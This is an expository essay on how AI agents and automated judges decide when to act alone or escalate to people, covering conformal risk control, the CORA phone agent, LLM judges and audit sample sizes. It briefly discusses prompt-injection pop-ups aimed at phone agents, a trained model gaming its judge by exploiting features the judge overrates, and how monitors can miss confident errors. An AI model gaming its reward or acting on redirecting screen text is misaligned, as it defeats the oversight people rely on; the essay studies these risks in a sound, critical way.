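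Ren and colleagues present the second comparison as the achievement. In their abstract they credit KnowNo with "improving efficiency and autonomy", and they report that it needed 10–24% less human help than the baselines. In Princeton University's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024), Allen Ren said the team wanted the robot to get enough help to reach the user's chosen level of success, but also wanted "to minimize the overall amount of help that the robot needs". That goal is reasonable, since few people would keep a household robot that asked about everything.

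In one example from Ren and colleagues, a person asks the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there are two drawers. Simple Set keeps three options and asks for help, while KnowNo keeps only the top drawer and acts without asking. Ren and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the language model towards top drawers. The person happened to mean the top drawer, so the trial counts as a success with no human help, even though the instruction was ambiguous and the robot guessed.

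A target of 85% success across all trials also allows an error rate well above 15% in the cases the robot handles alone. In the kitchen, the plan was wrong in 13% of trials, and the robot acted without help in 33%. If all the wrong plans came from trials in which it acted alone, its error rate in those trials was 39%. The rate was lower if some of the failures were trials in which the robot asked for help and the person stopped it because none of the options was right.

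Robotics researchers still measure progress partly by how little people have to do. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to predict both how well it will manage alone and how useful a person's help would be. In a user study, the robot explored better and its supervisors had less work. They trusted it about as much as they trusted simpler rules. Trust was slightly higher for alerts with a fixed trigger, such as the robot stopping, probably because people could see why the alert had come.

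### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction limits how often a set of answers leaves out the right one, but a phone agent needs a limit on how often it does something harmful. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to any loss (a numerical measure of how bad an outcome is) that has a known maximum and never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious.

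The operator chooses the average loss that it will tolerate, α. For each possible threshold, it adds up the losses on *n* past cases, adds the maximum loss once more to stand for the new case, and divides by *n* + 1. It then uses the least cautious threshold for which the result is no more than α. If a harmful action has a loss of 1 and everything else a loss of 0, the condition is

(harmful actions let through + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

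With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 5%, the operator can loosen the threshold until it lets through 49 harmful actions.

The argument for this starts with a hypothetical operator that already knows how the new case will turn out. It could pick the least cautious threshold that kept the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases within α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case's expected loss would also be within α. The real operator assumes the worst about the new case, so its threshold is at least as cautious, and a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the procedure is the same as ordinary conformal prediction if the loss is 1 whenever a set leaves out the right answer.

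The method also tends to use up nearly all of the permitted loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on software that marks polyps in images of the gut, setting a limit of 10% on the average share of each polyp the software could miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87%. Statisticians regard this as a strength, because software that missed far less than the limit would mark a lot of healthy tissue unnecessarily.

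### CORA, a phone agent with a harm budget

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian estimates its risk from 0 to 1. The agent carries out actions at or below a risk threshold. For riskier actions, a second model, the Diagnostician, can ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to reconsider, or abort. Only the request to confirm involves the user, so the user never reviews much of what CORA withholds. Another component, Goal-Lock, keeps the user's original goal fixed and treats on-screen text as untrusted, which protects against pop-ups and messages designed to redirect the agent.

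The user sets a risk budget, such as 1%. CORA assigns a loss of 1 when a harmful action goes ahead and 0 otherwise, and calibrates the threshold to keep the average loss within the budget. Since a blocked action counts as 0, the budget limits harmful actions that go ahead as a share of all the actions the agent proposes. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a 1% budget means at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. If the threshold blocked half of the proposed actions, harmful actions equal to 1% of all proposals would be 2% of the actions that went ahead. The second rate is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail completely for a loss that behaves this way.

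Feng and colleagues show the effect of calibration most clearly in a test on 1,075 labelled actions with a budget of 5%. They compared several fixed thresholds with the threshold calibrated to that budget, 0.952. The percentages they report correspond to the following counts.

| Risk threshold | Actions carried out | Harmful actions carried out | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 922 | 6 | 153 |
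| 0.9 | 957 | 20 | 118 |
| 0.952 (calibrated) | 967 | 26 | 108 |

Feng and colleagues call the calibrated threshold of 0.952 the best setting because it let the agent do the most and involved the Diagnostician least, while keeping harm at 2.42%, well under the budget. It also let through more than four times as many harmful actions as the threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.952 allowed 45 more actions, 20 of them harmful, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.952 allowed ten more, six of them harmful.

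These counts leave out what the Diagnostician does with a blocked action. In another test at the same threshold, which included the Diagnostician's decisions, the agent carried out 93.30% of actions and 5.67% were harmful, exceeding the 5% budget. This is probably because the Diagnostician let some blocked actions go ahead, while the guarantee applies only to the Guardian's threshold. When a crude rule replaced the Diagnostician, the harmful share rose to 8.84%.

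Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. The harmful tasks are split equally among misuse by the user, hostile content on the screen, and mistakes by the agent. On these tasks, CORA carried out harmful actions in 4.37% of all steps, against 3.58% for AutoGLM, the same kind of phone agent without CORA. But CORA scored higher on what the paper calls the "Goal Achievement Rate", 79.80% against 44.44%. The appendix defines this as the share of steps that the agent carried out, so it measures autonomy, not whether the agent achieved the goal.

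Some of the reported figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. Harm as a share of executed steps can't be lower than harm as a share of all steps, yet for OpenAI's GPT-5 the paper reports 0.34% of executed steps and 0.40% of all steps. This makes the details of the comparison with unprotected agents hard to trust.

Other results are more favourable. CORA called on the Diagnostician at 19.23% of steps in the harmful tasks but only 0.42% in the harmless ones. On 20 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, AutoGLM finished eight with CORA and six without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a third benchmark, MobileRisk, CORA detected 76% of the risky cases but raised false alarms on 54% of the safe ones.

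The guarantee doesn't cover the Phone-Harm results, because people wrote those tasks separately from the calibration data and the two sets aren't exchangeable. Real phones have the same problem, since apps, languages and screen layouts differ and keep changing. Feng and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to past cases from the apps the user opens, but they don't claim that it restores the original guarantee. They also keep all the steps of a task together when splitting the data, because consecutive steps resemble each other.

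### Why the target is the safety decision

KnowNo and CORA are both designed to use as little human help as a fixed error target permits. KnowNo does this by keeping the sets of options small, and CORA by choosing the highest risk threshold that fits the budget. Feng and colleagues advertise "Minimal Intervention Burden" on CORA's website. With this approach, a better model mainly reduces the number of questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual language model with the weaker GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks, the plan was still right 87% of the time, but the robot needed help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%. The stronger model therefore removed about a fifth of the human checks without changing the error rate.

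CORA's safety features can have the same effect. Without Goal-Lock, calibration set the risk threshold at 0.378 and harm was 4.19%. With Goal-Lock, calibration raised the threshold to 0.952 and harm was 2.42%. Had the threshold been 0.5 with Goal-Lock on, harm would have been 0.56%. This is the risk compensation described in the previous section, except that a formula makes the adjustment, without anyone deciding to take more risk.

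An operator that wants the improvement to go into safety has to lower the target or use a different rule. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a related method for agents that use software tools, finds all the thresholds that satisfy the risk limit and picks among them with an adjustable weight, which favours lower risk when small and fewer human reviews when large. An operator could use it to stay well below the limit. The method still starts from the premise that sending every case to a person is safe but not useful.

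The unit of the target matters as well as the number. KnowNo's target applies to a whole task, while CORA's applies to each step. In CORA's speed test, an average task took 110 seconds at about 21 seconds a step, or roughly five steps. For a task of that length, a 5% budget per step permits an average of one harmful action in every four tasks, which is a lot for an agent with access to a bank account.

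The target also depends on what counts as harm and how much each harm counts. CORA gives every harmful action the same loss, so sending money to the wrong person weighs as much as granting an unnecessary permission. A system can stay within its budget by avoiding common, minor harms while failing on rare, serious ones. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, describe this problem in agents that fill in the fields of a software command. An error in the payment recipient field is rare and dangerous, but a single overall budget averages it with many harmless fields. They give each kind of field its own budget and threshold, and pool only the rarest kinds, which have too few past cases.

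Both systems let the user set the limit on errors. Princeton's article notes, for example, that a user would tolerate far fewer errors from a surgical robot than from one that tidies a living room. Letting the user decide works well when the errors would harm the user, as with a misplaced bowl or an unwanted purchase, but less well when they would harm other people. In a third of CORA's harmful tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as stealing private data, and such a user has good reason to set a high limit.

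Unlike the cost rule, a target also takes no account of what a check would cost or prevent. Six of the last ten actions that CORA's calibration released were harmful. CORA skipped those ten checks because there was still room in the budget, whereas an operator following the cost rule would have skipped them only if a harmful action cost less than 1.7 times as much as a check.

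## Replacing human raters with a guaranteed error rate

To rank and train language models, developers need to know which of two answers people would prefer. Human raters used to make these comparisons, but another language model now often makes them because it is cheaper and faster. Nobody then sees where people would have disagreed with it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) has the judge model give a verdict only when its confidence passes a calibrated cut-off, and guarantees how often those verdicts will match people's choices. This guarantee covers only the cases that the system decides alone, so it is closer to what an operator needs before it stops checking than KnowNo's target, which also covered tasks in which a person helped.

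### Confidence from simulated raters

The simplest confidence score is the probability the judge assigns to its own verdict. Jung and colleagues found that this score was far too high. When GPT-4 judged chat answers from the AlpacaEval benchmark, its confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average.

Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, shows the judge a few past choices by one human rater and asks it to predict that rater's choice on the new pair. It repeats this with examples from other raters, usually five in all, and averages the probabilities. If the simulated raters disagree, confidence falls. This method shrank the gap to under 10 points. Discrimination improved too, from 0.64 to 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller judge, it rose from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.63.

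Imitating real people may contribute little to the improvement in calibration. When Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same examples with randomly assigned choices, the gap still fell to 11 points. Most of the improvement probably came from asking the question several times with different examples.

### How the method tests a cut-off

The method needs a set of comparisons that people have already rated. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500. The user chooses the highest acceptable disagreement rate, such as 10%, and the level of confidence required that the true rate stays under it, such as 90%. The method starts with a very strict cut-off, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the disagreements among the cases above the cut-off and uses that count to calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

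Suppose 200 cases pass a strict cut-off and people disagree with the judge on 10 of them. The measured rate is 5%, and the true rate is below 7.6% with 90% confidence, so the cut-off passes. At a looser cut-off, 300 cases pass with 24 disagreements. The measured rate is 8%, but the true rate could be as high as 10.4%, so this cut-off fails. The method stops there and uses the last cut-off that passed. It tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure because trying every cut-off and keeping the best would sometimes select one whose measured rate was low by chance.

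Jung and colleagues also tried setting the cut-off without allowing for sampling error. On summaries of forum posts, they chose the loosest cut-off whose measured disagreement was under 10%. With GPT-4 as the judge, this met the 10% target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

Because the test works for any judge, cheaper models can go first. Mistral-7B judges each pair. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. Each model has its own confidence cut-off, calibrated on the cases that earlier models passed on. The permitted 10% chance of a bad calibration is split equally among the three models. If each model's disagreement rate is within the limit, so is the rate for all their verdicts together.

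| Data | Target agreement | Automated share | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of forum posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Mixed tasks, ties allowed (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

With a target of 80% agreement with people on ChatArena, the automated share rose to 79.1%, and the two cheaper models produced 88.1% of the verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. These models are now far out of date, and a stronger judge would presumably handle more cases at the same target.

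### What happens to the human raters

The "escalate" in the title means passing a case to a stronger model. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains on that case and returns only the verdicts it has. The published procedure doesn't send the abstained cases to people, so an operator would have to add human review.

At the 85% target, the method gives verdicts on about 632 of 1,000 ChatArena comparisons and leaves the other 368 undecided. People would dispute about 90 of the verdicts. An operator that had paid people to rate all 1,000 comparisons could drop 632 of those ratings. An operator that had let GPT-4 judge them all would have had about 220 disputed verdicts. The method would remove more than half of those and identify 368 comparisons for people to rate. Jung and colleagues have the second operator in mind, since they start from a million comparisons, which they consider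 too many for people to rate.

The guarantee also covers only agreement with human raters, not correctness. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who "Nicola Tesla" is. One answer says only that Tesla was a great electrical engineer. The other is longer and calls Tesla "she" throughout. Every human rater preferred the longer answer, and so did Mistral-7B, so the case counts as a success.

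The system tends to abstain on cases that people also find hard. An average of 90% of raters agreed with the majority on the pairs that the system judged, compared with 82% on the pairs where it abstained.

### Later judges

In 2025 a method called COIN applied the same kind of statistical bound to models that answer questions. Work on judges followed with *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so *SCOPE* shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a judge gives an answer a 95% probability of being the better one when it comes first and 25% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the system treats the judge as unsure.

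SCOPE also has a simpler calibration rule. With an error limit of 10%, the number of errors among accepted calibration cases must be at least one less than a tenth of those cases, so 100 accepted verdicts may include at most nine errors. In tests on three benchmarks, the judges were wrong on 9.7% to 9.9% of automated cases, compared with 12% to 27% when they judged every case. The share of cases automated ranged from 25% for a small judge on a hard benchmark to 98% for a larger judge on an easier one. Like the methods in the previous section, SCOPE uses nearly all of the permitted error to automate more cases. Its guarantee is weaker than that of Jung and colleagues because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

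The test in *Trust or Escalate* works well only if disagreement tends to rise as the cut-off falls. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that this pattern weakens when a judge has to pick the best of many answers. They compared pairs of cut-offs and counted how often the stricter one had the lower agreement. For one large judge, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidate answers and 34% with twenty. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence didn't predict agreement. They use conformal prediction to make a shortlist, then let the judge choose from it or abstain. If each stage may fail 10% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement. The guarantee also relies on a pattern that they checked in experiments but couldn't prove.

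For questions of fact, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has a judge model search the web when its uncertainty is high, before it abstains. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, searching raised the share of cases one judge handled automatically from 5% to 74% with an error limit of 20%. With a limit of 5%, that share was zero.

Badshah and colleagues write that the judge flags the remaining cases for human review, but a footnote explains that they did not implement this review. In the main tests, another language model, rather than people, labeled the calibration cases by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so the error limit applies to disagreements with that model.

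The proof also has a gap, because it covers only a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance, while the standard procedure searches many pairs and keeps the one that automates the most. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter version that corrects for the search. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) builds the correction into its method, which fixes the list of cut-offs beforehand and divides the permitted chance of failure among them. If no cut-off passes, the method reports that the error limit is unattainable.

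### A good average can hide a bad group

Even if an operator has a guaranteed error rate, someone may still need to check the automated cases, because the guarantee is an average.

A 95% coverage guarantee can hold across 1,000 cases even if the answer sets contain the truth in 99% of 900 cases and only 59% of the other 100, since 891 + 59 = 950. In that example, 41 of the 50 misses fall on a tenth of the cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a starker example, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

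Earlier work had proved that, without further assumptions, the guarantee cannot hold for each individual case, as would be ideal, when cases vary continuously, as patients do in weight or blood pressure. No past patient is then exactly like the new one, so unless the operator assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, past data can't rule out something unusual about the new patient's exact combination of measurements. For numerical predictions, intervals that meet the guarantee for every patient are useless because they must be infinitely wide on average.

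Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. The misses are then at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. But 99.5% intervals are usually very wide. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group and every kind of data.

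The promise becomes feasible when the operator names the groups in advance. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives the usual definition, which requires coverage to reach the target within each named group. The simplest method calibrates a separate cut-off for each group. At 95% coverage, the formula from the previous section requires at least 19 labelled cases per group to give a usable cut-off, and many more to give a reliable one.

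Real data often has too many rare groups to guarantee an error rate for each one. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code and estimated that about 95% of admissions would fall under codes with fewer than five past examples. The sample is small, and the figure depends on how finely the codes divide patients. Rare codes can be merged into larger groups, but the average error rate for a merged group can hide a higher rate for some of the patients in it.

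An operator can also look for groups with poor coverage without defining them in advance. Zhou, Zhang and Tao (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, train a second model to predict how likely each answer set is to contain the correct answer. This can reveal such groups, but it needs labelled cases from them.

### Coverage of all cases and errors in automated ones

A coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, including those the system doesn't decide alone. At 90% coverage, 100 of 1,000 prediction sets may omit the correct answer. Suppose the operator automates the 500 cases whose sets contain a single answer. If all 100 errors are among them, 20% of the automated cases are wrong, twice the rate the operator expected.

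When there are only two possible answers, a prediction set that contains both always includes the correct one, so every error falls on a single-answer set (unless the method leaves some sets empty). *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) shows this in a two-class simulation, where the error rate is acceptable across all cases but far too high among single-answer sets.

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), Saka, who works for a company that sells legal AI, tested several ways of combining evidence to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The coverage guarantee held for every method, but one method did worse than chance on the cases where it was most confident. After Saka dropped that method and recalibrated, the system was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided without human review, and its errors in those cases came to 0.5% of all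 cases. These figures imply that it decided only about one case in six without review. The court had found a violation in 89.8% of all cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right that often.

Jung and colleagues, *SCOPE*, and Dong and Shinnou directly guarantee a limit on the error rate among automated cases, which fully answers the objection about sets. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) describes the medical version, which limits the error rate among patients who get no further examination. This approach automates a smaller share of cases, and its guarantee is still an average, so a group with a high error rate can remain hidden among the automated cases.

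### Rare and expensive errors

An error rate, like CORA's harm budget, gives every error the same weight. Suppose two systems each handle 10,000 cases without human review and are wrong in 1% of them, so both pass the same test. Every error by the first system costs $10, for a total of $1,000. The second makes 99 errors that cost $10 each and one that costs $100,000, for a total of $100,990.

In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) replaces the average loss with measures that concentrate on bad outcomes, such as the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. In tests on software that outlines tumours in medical images, Huang set limits of between 10% and 40% on this worst-tenth average and met them with a chosen probability of 80%.

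This works for severe losses that appear in the calibration data. If a disastrous error happens once in 10,000 cases, a calibration set of 500 has only about a 5% chance of containing one. Missed cancers raise the same problem. The operator needs a different safeguard for these errors, such as a rule that sends every answer about drug doses to a person, however confident the judge is.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

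All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of chat models and judging answers from another. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. At the 85% target, it automated 55% of cases, compared with 63% in the ordinary test.

Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later. Fewer than half of the top pages were the same, but the error rate stayed within the limit. But the questions and answers had not changed, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when users start asking about something new.

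Suppose a judge is wrong on 2% of English cases and 12% of French ones, and 90% of the calibration cases are English. Its average error is 3%. If half of the new cases are French, the average rises to 7%, although the judge is no worse at either language. Reweighting corrects for this by counting each French calibration case five times and each English one about 0.56 times, so that the calibration data matches the new language mix. The operator can then see the 7% error rate before automating anything and choose a stricter cut-off.

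To do this, the operator has to know how the mix has changed, and the error rate within each language has to stay the same. The operator must also already have some French cases, since weighting can't make up for a missing group. The formal guarantees reflect these conditions. In *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026), for example, the guarantee for a prediction set chosen from several candidates requires six assumptions and sample sizes that grow without limit.

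Reweighting doesn't help much against an opponent that exploits the judge's mistakes. In automated rating, the opponent may be the model in training. It gets a reward when the judge rates its answers highly, so training pushes it towards whatever the judge overrates, such as length, even if nobody intends this. After enough training, its answers may get high, confident ratings because of features that the calibration answers didn't have, and the old error rate would then no longer apply. Badshah and colleagues list "strategic model behaviors" among the things that could weaken SCOPE's guarantee.

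### Losing the labels

An operator could detect a rise in the automated judge's error rate by comparing its verdicts with those of people, but only while people still rate some of the cases it decides. Human ratings may remain available for the cases where the judge abstained, but its confidence was low in those cases, so they reveal little about the errors it makes with high confidence. The error rate among automated cases could double without human raters seeing any change in their own work.

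Most methods for conformal prediction on a changing stream of cases don't solve this, because they need feedback on whether their earlier predictions were right. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) assume that the system never gets this feedback. For each case, it can either issue a set of answers or request the true label, but not both. One example is a lightweight safety monitor for a language model, which either handles an input itself or passes it to a person or a stronger model.

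Their method collects labels at random. It keeps a running score for each possible threshold on a list. When it collects a label, it calculates how every threshold would have done on that case and scales up the result to account for the unlabelled cases. In the remaining cases, it picks a threshold at random, strongly favouring those with high scores. For *T* cases, it collects labels at a rate of 1 in the cube root of *T*, which is 10% of 1,000 cases or 1% of a million.

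The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as the adversary fixed it in advance, so it doesn't require exchangeability. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method of choosing which labels to request does better than requesting them at random. Ordinary escalation, which requests labels only for cases that look doubtful, therefore can't replace random checks when an adversary may be involved.

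The guarantee is loose for small numbers of cases. With 100 possible thresholds, its formula allows average coverage to fall about 5 percentage points below the chosen level over a million cases, and about 53 points below it over a thousand. Coverage in the experiments could be well above the guaranteed minimum. The guarantee again applies to answer sets and averages, so coverage can still be poor for some groups, and errors can be concentrated in single answers. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that adapts to its judge during training, because it requires a sequence fixed in advance and such a model reacts to the judge's verdicts.

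### How many cases to audit

A simpler way to keep some labels is to have people recheck a random sample of the automated cases. Suppose the true error rate is 1%. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. An operator who audits 299 random cases and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This is the zero-error case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, one of the two bounds that Dong and Shinnou use to set their cut-offs.

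For other limits, dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the number of clean cases needed. Bounding the rate below 5% takes 59 clean cases, and bounding it below 0.1% takes 2,995. To allow one error in the sample and still bound the rate below 1%, an operator needs 473 cases, and to allow two it needs 628. The operator has to choose the sample size beforehand, because an auditor who keeps adding cases until the result looks good can get one by luck.

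Good systems often fail a test that allows no errors in the sample. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 299 cases will have no errors only 22% of the time. If the rate is 0.1%, this rises to 74%. To pass reliably, an operator therefore needs either a system much better than the limit or a larger audit.

The number of cases an operator must check hardly depends on how many the system handles. For an operator with a million automated cases, 299 is 0.03%, so continuing to check takes very little work compared with full review. Office A from the earlier example automates 800 cases per batch and would have to reread more than a third of them. If it audited only 40 per batch, it would need eight batches to reach 299, and the error rate might change in the meantime.

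Auditing ten groups separately requires 2,990 clean cases, 299 for each group. The auditors also have to recognise errors. If they miss half of them, a clean sample of 299 only shows that the true error rate is below 2%.

For matters of taste, a sample with no apparent errors is practically impossible. Even on the ChatArena pairs that the system judged, about one rater in ten disagreed with the majority. If one person checked each verdict, a judge that always sided with the majority would appear wrong about 30 times in 299.

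## Language models choosing whether to act or escalate

The automated raters in the previous section used a cut-off tested on labelled cases. Many agents have no such cut-off and decide for themselves whether to go ahead or ask, as Claude Code does when it stops to ask its user a question. The model learned its escalation threshold in training, and the operator may not know what it is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose proof of the cost rule appeared earlier, measured this threshold in eight models.

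### An experiment on eight models

The experiment used records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A prediction was correct if it matched the record, so a loan prediction was correct if it agreed with the lender's decision, whether or not the borrower would have repaid. A fifth task, on whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, was a side check, and the six models tested on it escalated between 68% and 100% of the time.

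In each trial, the model read a case and a hint, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The hints came from a decision tree, a simple statistical model fitted to past cases. The hints gave every language model the same information about how reliable a prediction was, so that differences in escalation would mostly reflect caution. In the basic version, the prompt did not include the cost of an error or a review.

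For each model, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to how often it escalated against the accuracy given in the hint. They call the accuracy at which the line predicts escalation half the time the implicit threshold. By the cost rule, a threshold of *p* makes sense if an error costs 1/(1 − *p*) times as much as a review. The last column of the table gives this ratio.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
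|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No cost fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No cost fits |

GPT-5-mini behaves as if an error is about as bad as two reviews, and the smaller GPT-5-nano as if it is as bad as eleven. A threshold above 100% means the fitted escalation rate was still above one half at perfect accuracy. Size didn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model is less so. Describing each model with a single number simplifies the results, because some models' escalation rates both rose and fell as accuracy increased.

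Whether these thresholds are too high or too low depends on the job. If an error costs as much as four reviews, the right threshold is 75%, and six of the eight models escalate work they should do themselves. If an error costs as much as 50 reviews, as in the example of the two offices, the right threshold is 98%, and six of the eight act alone when they should escalate. Four models escalate too often for the first job and too rarely for the second. If an operator installs one of these models without measuring its threshold, the amount of human review will depend on how the developer trained the model.

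DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had with a 90% hint, they inferred that it estimated its accuracy at 90%. Actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%, while the inferred estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. The method is indirect, since a model might escalate less without a hint because its prompt no longer contains an error rate.

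### What prompting and training changed

In the next test, the prompt stated that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju counted how often two models made the choice that the 75% threshold requires.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
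| Hint, costs and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Longer reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but it also made the model escalate less, so the model did not follow the rule more often. Qwen followed the rule more often only when it was also given the costs.

Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of a review. The examples came from three of the tasks and used cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model chose correctly at least 98% of the time in every test, including tests that worded the costs differently. It made no mistakes on film ratings, which were not in its training.

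The model's arithmetic carried over to the new task. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from the wrong number. At a cost ratio of 4, where small differences in accuracy matter most, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. A model can therefore learn to use an accuracy figure without being able to supply a correct one. In the experiment, the figure in the hint came from a decision tree fitted to thousands of labelled cases. An operator without such labels has to rely on the agent's own confidence.

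### Why a long task is harder to score

An agent that repairs software or books a trip may take dozens of steps, and the operator wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the task succeeds about 90% of the time with 10 steps, 61% with 50 and 37% with 100.

Steps are rarely independent, because each one builds on what the agent has already done. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an example in which one toss of a coin decides two steps. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance of success and so does the task. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, each still has a 50% chance, but the task always fails. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% either way. For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ, the chance that both succeed is

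*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of two steps, its chance of succeeding at both is 81% if the outcomes are independent and 85.5% if their correlation is 0.5. An agent with perfectly calibrated confidence in every step can therefore still give the operator the wrong chance of success for the whole task if it misjudges this correlation.

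It is also often unclear until much later whether a step was right, so there is nothing to calibrate against in the meantime. Tools add errors that a model can't find by examining itself, such as a search that returns an outdated page. Even a correct estimate of the risk doesn't determine whether the model should act or ask the user, because a question might prevent failure in one task but come too late in another with the same chance of failure.

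An operator can check a single answer by asking the model the same question several times and seeing whether the answers agree. Doing this at every step of an agent's task multiplies the computation required, and nobody can safely repeat a whole run in which the agent sends messages or deletes files. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect signs of error in a model's internal activity, but this requires access that sellers of closed models rarely give. Asking the agent how confident it is takes almost no extra computation and works with any model.

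### How well stated confidence predicted failure

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports tests of this signal. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its next action and the chance that it would complete the task. One set of tasks was 300 questions that required looking up several facts, with a limit of six steps. The other was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent finds and moves objects, with a limit of 50 steps. The last three columns of the table give discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

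| Task and model | Success rate | Stated chance of success | Step confidences multiplied | Number of steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Household, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Household, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On the household tasks, the step count predicted failure better than the agent's own forecast, because failing runs continued towards the step limit. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing, so an operator who escalated runs when it reported low confidence would have escalated the wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and stronger model, answered 72% of the same questions correctly. Its forecasts ranked its runs better than the step count did, but its calibration error was about twice that of the older Qwen model.

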